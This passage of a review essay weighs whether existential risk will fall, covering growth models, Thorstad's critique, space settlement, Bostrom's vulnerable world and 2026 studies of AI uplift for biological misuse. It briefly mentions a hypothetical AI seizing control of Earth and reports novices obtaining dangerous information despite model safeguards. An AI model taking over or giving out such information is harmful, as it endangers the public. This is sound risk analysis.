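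The models also describe what happens when all technology speeds up together, so they are little help in judging a policy that speeds up or slows down AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace of technology.

### Thorstad's objections and the reply

Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft used a different formula. It divided workers between a sector that produces consumption goods and a sector that produces safety, each with its own technology, and set the hazard rate at

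δ = constant × (consumption output)^ε ÷ (safety output)^β

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that a society in this model will "pivot to safety" once it is rich enough. Faster growth may raise the yearly risk before the pivot, but it can still be worthwhile because it brings the pivot sooner.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it works. People who think existential risk is high mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, which come from advancing technology, not from how much people consume. Technology is an input to the economy and consumption is an output, so results about consumption need not hold for technology.

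He also doubts that moving workers and research into safety will always make people safer. No amount of extra labour can stop a large asteroid without the technology to deflect it, and someone could use that technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. For this reason, Ord and others worried about existential risk think developing it would be a bad idea.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the source of risk, because the model's hazard rate now rises with technology itself. The forum review *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* partly defends even the old formula, on the grounds that ideas in academic papers do no damage until somebody puts them into practice. This argument is more convincing for nuclear weapons, which take a large industrial effort, than for a weapon that many people could make cheaply.

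The asteroid example still casts doubt on the assumption that β is larger than α. Nobody has measured either number. Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt the assumption partly because without it civilization is doomed however fast it grows. That is a fair reason to study the hopeful case, but it isn't evidence that β is larger.

An earlier instalment of the same review, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, found the 2020 conclusions "not very robust" because they depended heavily on one simple formula for the hazard rate. It advised readers with no prior opinion to move only a little towards them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since proved more general versions that do not need a particular formula. These are more robust, but they still hold only if people can buy enough safety and choose to do so.

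### Whether anyone will pay

Actual spending on safety looks far too low. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a ten-thousandth of one percent of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work that also protects against smaller disasters. Even so, the gap between actual and recommended spending is very large. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, cites a 2025 analysis by Jones of how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Jones's baseline answer is more than 8 percent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

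Leigh's explanation is that survival is a global public good. A country that funds safer laboratories or AI safeguards bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each government hopes others will pay. Future people, who have the most to lose, cannot vote or bargain. Companies earn much more from more capable technology than from protection that also benefits their rivals.

Faster growth can still reduce the risk when governments underinvest in safety. Suppose governments always gave survival a tenth of the weight that an ideal planner would. In a rough calculation with the simulation's numbers, risk still follows a Kuznets curve, but it peaks about 80 years later and nearly five times as high. The chance of surviving forever drops from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent. A leap forward would still help by shortening the dangerous period, but following the curve would no longer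 mean that a civilization will probably survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could also make speed harmful, as would happen if governments fell further behind the faster technology advanced.

Shulman raised a more basic problem in 2019, in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, "no matter how high consumption levels are". The Kuznets curve depends on people caring less about extra consumption as they get richer, but getting richer gives a government no reason to stop spending on protection from a rival that is getting richer too.

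## The case that no lasting fall in risk should be expected

Thorstad's doubts about the growth models are part of a broader argument. He takes high estimates of today's existential risk as given and asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall soon, fall very far and then stay low. His interest in the question is ethical. He wants to calculate how much good it does to reduce existential risk, and the result depends almost entirely on how long the danger lasts and how much risk remains afterwards.

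### What it is worth to reduce the risk

*High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Adding up the centuries, each weighted by the chance of getting through it, gives

value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

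With v set to 1, this is also the number of centuries humanity can expect to last. That is 4 centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone, the cut is worth only f × v in the model, even though every later generation depends on this one surviving. With f at 10 percent, a risk of 20 percent becomes 18 percent, and the cut is worth a tenth of a century. It raises the chance of getting through this century by two percentage points, and a civilization that gets through can expect only five centuries in all, counting this one, so the expected gain is 2 percent of five centuries.

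If the risk were 2 percent in every century, the same proportional cut would add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future at stake would average fifty centuries. The cut would again be worth a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century.

This is awkward for people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is vastly more important than, say, fighting poverty. Thorstad tries several assumptions that might help them. One is that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one, which makes survival worth more. If value grows as the square of the number of centuries and risk stays at 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value grows as the cube, which might happen if settlers spread through space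 in all directions at a steady speed, the same cut is worth 60.5 times as much. But if value grows as the square and the risk is only 0.2 percent per century, the cut would be worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century.

Lowering the risk in every future century does not help much either. A permanent 10 percent cut, from 20 to 18 percent per century, adds about half a century to humanity's expected survival. A permanent 90 percent cut adds 45 centuries, for a total of only 49, because humanity would still face a 2 percent risk each century.

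### A short danger and a long safety

The assumption that makes the biggest difference is a time of perils. Thorstad supposes that the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls to a post-peril risk, r_l, for ever. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The first part is humanity's gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than f × v. The second part is the gain after the danger has passed. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century, f × r, by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the expected length of the safe period.

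Take a risk of 20 percent for two centuries, followed by 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent cut. The first part is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or about 0.04 centuries. The second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the chance of surviving the other nineteen is only 1.4 percent, and the total drops to about 0.4 centuries. Thorstad gives these values, in centuries, for a 10 percent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent:

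| Post-peril risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The text of the draft gives 160 centuries for the case of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 percent. This is a mistake, since the formula and the table both give 16.

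Thorstad illustrates the difference between brief and lasting risk with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend. If they will probably live a long life afterwards, they should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. If they face the same daily risk for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time that is left.

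The same assumptions also determine how long humanity can expect to last. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, humanity survives for about 640 centuries on average. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the average falls to about 15 centuries, and if the risk never falls, it is 4.

Thorstad concludes that believing in a high risk generally weakens the case for reducing it, but this doesn't hold when the dangerous period is short. In his formula, the gain after the danger has passed grows with the risk per century as long as that risk is below 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1 percent per century, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when that risk is 20 percent, but only 9 when it is 10 percent. Someone who expects a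 brief danger and a very safe future can therefore consistently treat a high risk as a reason for urgency, though they need evidence for that future.

### Stronger technology and the hope for wisdom

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad suggests that the same reasoning should lead them to expect more risk in the future, because technology will probably become far more powerful. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why people's ability to manage technology will improve faster than its dangers grow.

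This argument puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it does not show that the risk will rise. More powerful technology can include more powerful defences, so the risk depends on whether defences improve more than the means of destruction. Thorstad examines three explanations for a fall: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. He does not examine protective technology, such as the cheap sensors and clean indoor air on Shulman's list, as a separate explanation.

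Thorstad objects that Sagan and Ord hardly say what wisdom would consist of, why it should grow quickly or how it would reduce the risk. Bostrom has written that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks the improvement would be much too small. The risk would have to fall two-thousandfold, from 20 percent a century to 0.01 percent, and slightly better public reasoning is unlikely to achieve that.

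In his more ambitious version, Ord treats humanity as a single agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individual people stayed much as they are. Thorstad tests two of these. On unity, he points out that a country with 5 percent of the world's population already has reason to protect its own people. If it united with everyone else, its government would care about at most twenty times as many people, so avoiding catastrophe would become at most twenty times as important to it.

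That calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity. Countries build nuclear weapons and race for military technology because they fear each other, a point Shulman made about the growth models. A united humanity would have no rival to arm against, so the danger could fall by much more than a factor of twenty. But nobody has explained how rival powers would unite within a few centuries, so Thorstad's request for details remains unanswered.

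Thorstad accepts that institutions can encourage patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and citizens' assemblies can represent people not yet born. But he doubts that such reforms could persuade impatient voters to make great sacrifices for people in the far future, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. People alive today also want to survive, so this objection is weaker than it looks, and the obstacle is as much a lack of cooperation as a lack of patience. For example, even with no weight given to future generations, Jones's analysis of AI risk justifies spending far more than governments do now.

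### Whether other worlds would make humanity safe

Sagan had a more concrete proposal than wisdom. Right after introducing the time of perils, he wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" to stay alive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is humanity's only realistic way to survive in the long term, and Elon Musk gives survival as one of his main reasons for wanting a colony on Mars. A single disaster can kill everyone while they all live on one planet, but if people lived on many worlds with different environments and governments, it would take a series of unrelated disasters to kill them all.

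Distance protects very well against natural hazards. An asteroid that hit Earth would not harm Mars, and large asteroids are extremely unlikely to strike both in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next hundred years at about one in ten thousand, a tiny part of his estimate of total existential risk. Settlements could also survive a ruined climate on Earth, but Ord puts that existential risk at one in a thousand. He is among those who doubt that settling space would end the time of perils.

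Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from AI and engineered pathogens, and Thorstad doubts that nearby settlements would offer much protection from either. An AI able to take over the whole Earth would hardly be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". People who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to other planets too.

He is more convincing about AI than about disease. A flight to Mars takes about half a year with today's rockets, so an infected crew would usually fall ill before landing, and people in sealed habitats could isolate a disease more easily than people in a city. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory by accident might never reach Mars, though one designed to stay dormant or carried there on purpose still could. But until a settlement can survive without supplies from Earth, a disaster on Earth would also kill the settlers, though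 more slowly.

A simple calculation shows why the number of settlements matters less than the kind of risk. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance per century of a local disaster that kills everyone there, and that these disasters are independent. If at least one settlement survives, its people resettle the others before the next century. Suppose there is also a shared risk, s, of a disaster that reaches every settlement. With k settlements, the chance that humanity dies out in a given century is

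s + (1 − s) × 0.1^k

| Settlements | No shared risk | Shared risk of 1 percent | Shared risk of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 19% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Without shared risk, each new settlement makes humanity ten times safer, and a civilization that kept expanding could survive indefinitely. With a shared risk of 10 percent per century, the second settlement helps a great deal, the third helps a little, and the rest make almost no difference. Even with a thousand settlements, humanity's half-life would be about 6.6 centuries.

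Greater distances could lower the shared risk. Ćirković notes that if nothing travels faster than light, a civilization spread over many light years may have years to prepare for a catastrophe that starts in one place. The nearest star system is a little over four light years away. A hostile ship moving at 1 percent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to get there, while a radio warning would take about four. The advantage disappears if the threat also travels as a signal, such as a harmful computer program, because it could arrive with the warning.

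Thorstad's main objection to seeking safety by settling other stars is that it would come too late. It will be thousands of years before people live around many stars, and if the risk is 20 percent a century, humanity has only about a 1 percent chance of lasting two thousand years. Settling other stars could help keep a civilization safe after it had escaped the present danger, but it is a poor way to escape that danger.

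Settling space may even add to the danger. Thorstad cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) and a 2018 paper by Phil Torres for the view that settlement would increase existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Settlements could develop separate interests and fear each other, and the asteroid-steering technology that worries Ord would give them a weapon.

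If every settlement adds to the shared risk, there can be too many of them. Suppose each settlement after the first adds half a percentage point to that risk. Going from one settlement to three lowers the total risk from 10 percent a century to 1.1 percent, but with ten settlements it rises to 4.5 percent, and with twenty-one it is back to 10 percent. The half point is invented, and nobody knows the real figure, but having many settlements clearly doesn't guarantee safety if they can attack one another.

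### The argument from AI

Thorstad sets aside what may be the most popular reason to expect a lasting fall in risk, which is that advanced AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. In a note in *High risk, low reward*, he says the conceptual and empirical questions are too difficult to address in one paper. The omission limits his conclusion considerably, since two of Shulman's seven reasons rely on AI.

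*Charting the precipice*, David Bernard's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the AI version of the argument. Bernard lists eighteen premises that a strong form of it might need, covering the present danger, AI's ability to remove it, the value of the future and the ethical theory that makes this value count. If all eighteen were necessary and independent, and each had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038 percent. At 75 percent each, it would be 0.56 percent.

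Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously, because multiplying a long list of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Some premises may be unnecessary, and many are probably correlated, since an AI that can prevent pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a hostile AI.

Many of the premises are also irrelevant to how long humanity will last. Whether farm animals will suffer in the future, or whether future lives should count as much as present ones, affects how good survival would be but not how likely it is. Five premises bear directly on whether aligned AI would bring a lasting fall in risk:

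- It can solve the other existential risks.
- It can also stop misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- People with bad aims never get control of it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

If these five premises were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 59 percent at 90 percent each, 24 percent at 75 percent each and 3 percent at 50 percent each. These figures would be higher if the premises tend to be true together. The AI version is therefore uncertain but far from absurd, provided that humanity first manages to build aligned AI. The weakest premise is probably that the AI stays aligned, because this has to remain true for as long as the safety is supposed to last.

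Bernard also points out that another technology or a political change could bring lasting safety, so the total chance of lasting safety is higher than the chance that AI brings it.

### More than one dangerous period

Thorstad's model allows only a single fall in risk. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (Muñoz Morán, 2023) replaces it with a formula that works for any path of risk over time. The formula multiplies the chance of surviving through each year by that year's value, then adds up the results to get the expected value of the future. A safety measure is worth the difference between the totals with and without it. In one example, the risk is about 20 percent over the first hundred years and then 0.01 percent a year until year 10,000. Halving the risk for five years is then worth almost 29 years of a world like today's.

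The more general formula can model a series of dangerous periods, which Muñoz Morán calls great filters, separated by safer eras. AI might be the first filter and some later invention the second. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the same research, treats the time of perils as the special case with one filter and concludes that the more general hypothesis is more plausible because it assumes less.

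With Muñoz Morán's default numbers, a second filter lowers the value of a brief reduction in risk by only about a fifth to a quarter. If the reduction lasts 2,000 years, the second filter makes it more valuable, because the same measure then protects people during both dangerous periods.

The outlook is much worse if the filters never stop. Suppose humanity faces one century of 20 percent risk in every thousand years and no risk in between. It would look safe 90 percent of the time, but about half of such civilizations would be gone after three filters, or roughly 3,000 years. A long quiet period would therefore not show that a civilization had reached lasting safety. Expecting lasting safety requires a reason to think that dangerous inventions will run out or that later ones will meet much better defences.

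A slow decline in risk adds little to the value of reducing it. Muñoz Morán also considers a risk that declines exponentially towards a minimum. With the default numbers and every year equally valuable, a small one-year reduction in risk is worth about 18 times as much under a time of perils as under a constant risk, but only 5 percent more under the gradual decline than under a constant risk.

### How likely a lasting fall is before looking at the evidence

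Thorstad's case depends on how strange it is to expect a lasting fall in risk, because a stranger hypothesis needs stronger arguments. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad argues that it is strange. The hypothesis combines several claims: that the risk this century is startlingly high, perhaps 10 to 20 percent; that it will drop within a few centuries; that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude; and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Each claim excludes many other ways the future could go. Thorstad says it is not obvious that the combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1 percent, or even one in 100,000.

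His critics can answer that the alternatives are strange too. Humanity's long history rules out a risk that has always been near 20 percent a century, so anyone who accepts the high estimates already believes that the risk recently jumped from almost nothing. After such a jump, it could stay high, keep rising, go up and down, or fall again. All of these possibilities include the surprising jump, so it counts no more against a later fall than against the others.

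This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a fall in risk as far-fetched, but it supports only a fall of some kind. A quick, very deep and permanent fall is a small part of the range of possible outcomes, and some general assumptions favour the others. For example, if large changes in risk are rare, the present high level should last a long time. These arguments are too abstract to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten, so neither side should be very confident.

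People who survive for a long time will have better evidence about whether risk falls, but nobody can use that evidence until the danger is over. Suppose someone today gives a 10 percent probability to a risk of 20 percent per century that drops to 0.1 percent after two centuries, and a 90 percent probability to a risk that stays at 20 percent. If humanity is still around after twenty centuries, that person's descendants should be about 86 percent confident that the risk fell, because very few civilizations would survive that long at a constant 20 percent.

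### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes, argues that the possibility of a time of perils matters even if it is unlikely, because even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. To show that reducing existential risk has only modest value, a critic would have to show that lasting safety is vanishingly unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

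A calculation of averages supports Yetter-Chappell. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent a century forever, and a 1 percent chance that it falls after two centuries to Shulman's suggested level of one in a million a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, then adds about 160 centuries to the average survival time, nearly all of them from the unlikely hopeful case. If the hopeful case had only a one in a million chance, it would add less than a fiftieth of a century. The value of the cut therefore depends heavily on whether the probability of the hopeful case is nearer 1 percent or one in a million.

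Thorstad calls Yetter-Chappell's argument the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that it gives no evidence for the probability it uses. He argues that anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes. His example is that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and he says he would happily give this a probability below 10^(−100). He adds that most specific claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities because they exclude one another. In his view, people have to argue for a probability of 1 percent rather than assume it.

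He also warns about repeating this move. A supporter might accept a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall, then a 1 percent chance that the future will be as large as they hope, then a 1 percent chance that their ethical theory is correct. Each step divides the expected value by a hundred, so enough steps would make even an astronomical figure small. Thorstad combines many such doubts, none of which has to be decisive alone.

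Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that the 1 percent was only an illustration of how expected value works, and that a time of perils is far more credible than eternal carols. That seems right, because Sagan, Ord and Shulman have described ways the risk could fall, while nobody has described how eternal carols could come about. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but the later version of the paper says only that it is not well supported. Either judgement is compatible with a probability of 1 percent or much more.

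As with Shulman's estimate, a small chance of lasting safety raises the average survival time far more than the odds of survival. In the example with a 1 percent chance of safety, humanity lasts about 6,400 centuries on average, but its chance of lasting even ten centuries is almost exactly the same as it would be with no chance of safety.

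## The case that risk rises as destructive power spreads

Thorstad's doubts don't settle whether the risk will stay level or climb. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom describes how it could climb if new inventions put the means of mass destruction within reach of many more people, or give governments stronger reasons to use them.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than care, and he points out that people can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

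Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. The physicists who discovered this could not have kept it secret for long, since others would have discovered it too, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal. Even if only a tiny share of people wanted to destroy a city, many cities would have been destroyed.

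The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
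- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries see their vital security at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. That is much less than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity always recovers. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

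He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with apocalyptic aims are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
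| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in the belief that it is worth the risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter |

Physicists consider the last example almost impossible, but their calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the scientists behind Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15.

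Type 0 is a transition risk and Type 1 is a state risk. Bostrom says a Type 1 vulnerability is permanent if no protection is possible, but can end if protection becomes affordable. In the second case, his hypothesis is compatible with a time of perils.

### Many people with a small chance each

The physician John Sotos turned the Type 1 danger into a simple model in 2019. It has one parameter for a civilization's biotechnology, roughly the number of people, E, who could use it to end civilization. The other parameter is for psychology and society, roughly the chance per year, P, that any one of them does. The civilization's lifetime, L, then has an upper limit:

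L < 1/(E × P)

The product E × P is a hazard rate. If a million people could end civilization and each had a one in 100 million chance per year of doing so, the hazard rate would be 1 percent a year and civilization would last about 100 years on average. It would have a 37 percent chance of lasting one century and a 5 percent chance of lasting three. Any other danger would shorten its expected lifetime further.

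Each of the million would need a yearly chance of about one in 10 billion to bring the risk down to 1 percent a century, and one in 100 trillion to reach Shulman's one in a million a century. No screening of people's character could get the chance nearly that low, so if the power to end civilization ever became common, safety would depend on stopping attacks or surviving them.

Sotos's model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology. This estimate is far too confident. Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to help set the model's biotechnology parameter. Published papers are evidence of how many people have biological skills, but having those skills is very different from being able to end civilization. In a lecture on human extinction published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh notes that no known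 disease combines the worst levels of contagiousness, deadliness and resistance to treatment.

Sotos also calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left. Any constant hazard gives this result, since halving a number 80 times divides it by about 10^24. He offers this decline as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has found no sign of other civilizations despite the many places they could have arisen.

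The mathematician Cooper (2013) had already offered a similar explanation in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. He argued that any species that reaches its space age will almost immediately work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself once some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. If such civilizations lasted 8,000 years on average, with a constant hazard, the risk would be about 1.2 percent a century. If a million people were able to design such a pathogen, each would have about a one in 8 billion chance of destroying the civilization in a given year.

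An average lifetime of 8,000 years is far longer than Sotos's decades to centuries, but a different guess about how many people could end civilization and how likely they are to try is enough to produce it. Nobody has measured either number. We can't settle the matter from the silence of the galaxy, because civilizations might be rare for other reasons. In 1978, Sagan called it premature to conclude from the silence that civilizations destroy themselves (quoted in Nielsen, 2023).

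Sotos's model does explain well how quickly a spreading capability could become dangerous. Suppose only a thousand people could end civilization today, and each had a one in 100 million chance of doing so in any year. If their number never changed, civilization would last 100,000 years on average. If it doubled every ten years, the chance of surviving the first 50 years would be 99.6 percent, and people could live through them without any sign of trouble. But the chance of surviving would fall to 86 percent after 100 years and less than 1 percent after 150.

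### Attacks that come together, and attacks that fail

Sotos's formula treats each person's decision whether to attack as independent of everyone else's, but real attackers belong to groups, share ideologies and copy each other. Whether these connections make the world safer depends on how many successful attacks it takes to end civilization.

Clustering of attacks lengthens a civilization's expected survival if a single attack can destroy it, but can shorten it if destruction takes many attacks close together. Suppose one attack is enough, and successful attacks average one per century. If they came in groups of ten, there would be only one group every thousand years, and civilization would last ten times as long on average. Now suppose civilization could survive losing ten cities a year but not a hundred. If attackers acted independently and destroyed ten a year on average, they would practically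 never destroy a hundred in one year. If they acted in waves that destroyed a hundred, the same average would bring a fatal wave about once a decade. Bostrom expects one attack to lead to imitation, because it would show everyone else what was possible.

A more important assumption is that a successful attack ends civilization. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated the danger from lone attackers much as Sotos did. He multiplied the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. He then considered what would happen without added safeguards if AI gave another tenth of science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and could also help with planning.

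| | Present estimate | With such AI and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a dangerous virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15 percent a year | about 1 percent a year |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 a year | 14,000 a year |

The AI scenario almost matches the earlier example of a million people who each have a one in 100 million chance per year. But in Righetti's estimate the result is an epidemic that kills about 2.5 million people, a disaster from which civilization would recover. If one in a thousand such epidemics ended civilization, the expected lifetime would be 100,000 years instead of 100. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

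Righetti's figures are very uncertain. His range for the AI scenario is 0.15 to 13 percent a year, and the eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.6 percent. He also leaves out attacks by states. His estimate of expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year if AI discovered new viruses.

In his estimates, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because he thinks the newcomers would be less likely to try. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected an even weaker link. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. Sotos's formula is probably too simple, because it makes risk proportional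 to the number of capable people.

Leigh cites a search of the historical record that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. He infers that the attackers lacked ability, not motivation, since they kept trying with whatever they had. If he is right, we can learn little from that record about what would happen once the ability became common.

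### Whether AI is spreading the ability

The 2026 evidence on this is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the systems' safeguards.

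In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks, with or without AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it, though those with AI got further through the individual steps. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI system.

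One of the trial's organisers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), called the result a snapshot of mid-2025 that had surprised many experts. That snapshot is now well out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. The novices therefore failed partly because they were clumsy and partly because of the AI's bad advice, which is becoming less common.

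Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also doubt that inexperience is much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models still struggled to carry a design task through from start to finish, even though they had become better at answering biology questions, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

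Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. A small improvement for a skilled person could matter more than a large one for a beginner who still can't finish the work.

Together, these findings are good evidence that AI is spreading knowledge and fairly good evidence that it is starting to spread practical ability. They are not evidence that many people can now cause a pandemic, let alone end civilization. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

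### Whether defence can keep up

Leigh treats the risk as a race between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Sotos's model has only the first of these, but it is easy to add the second. Suppose attackers would end civilization at a rate of 1 percent a year today and their number doubles every ten years. Suppose also that defences improve steadily, so that the share of attacks that get through keeps halving. The result depends on how long each halving takes:

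| Time for defences to halve the share of attacks that succeed | Survive 50 years | Survive 100 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 26% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10 years | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| 5 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

These speeds are invented, but the example shows that defences that only keep pace with the attackers would leave the risk at 1 percent a year for ever. To make civilization safe, defences have to improve faster than the attackers do.

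In biology, attackers have some advantages. They can choose the disease, the time and the place, while defenders have to protect almost everyone. Many tools serve both sides, since research that improves vaccines can also improve pathogens. But some defences work against any disease, even new ones. Leigh's examples include wastewater monitoring, surveillance that doesn't require knowing which pathogen to look for, and quickly adaptable vaccine methods. Governments also have far more money and skilled staff than a lone attacker.

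Checks on synthetic DNA orders work earlier, by making the materials harder to obtain. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Gounder points to gaps in American DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research, and notes that Anthropic blocked the worrying conversations voluntarily. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, so that nobody needs their own machine.

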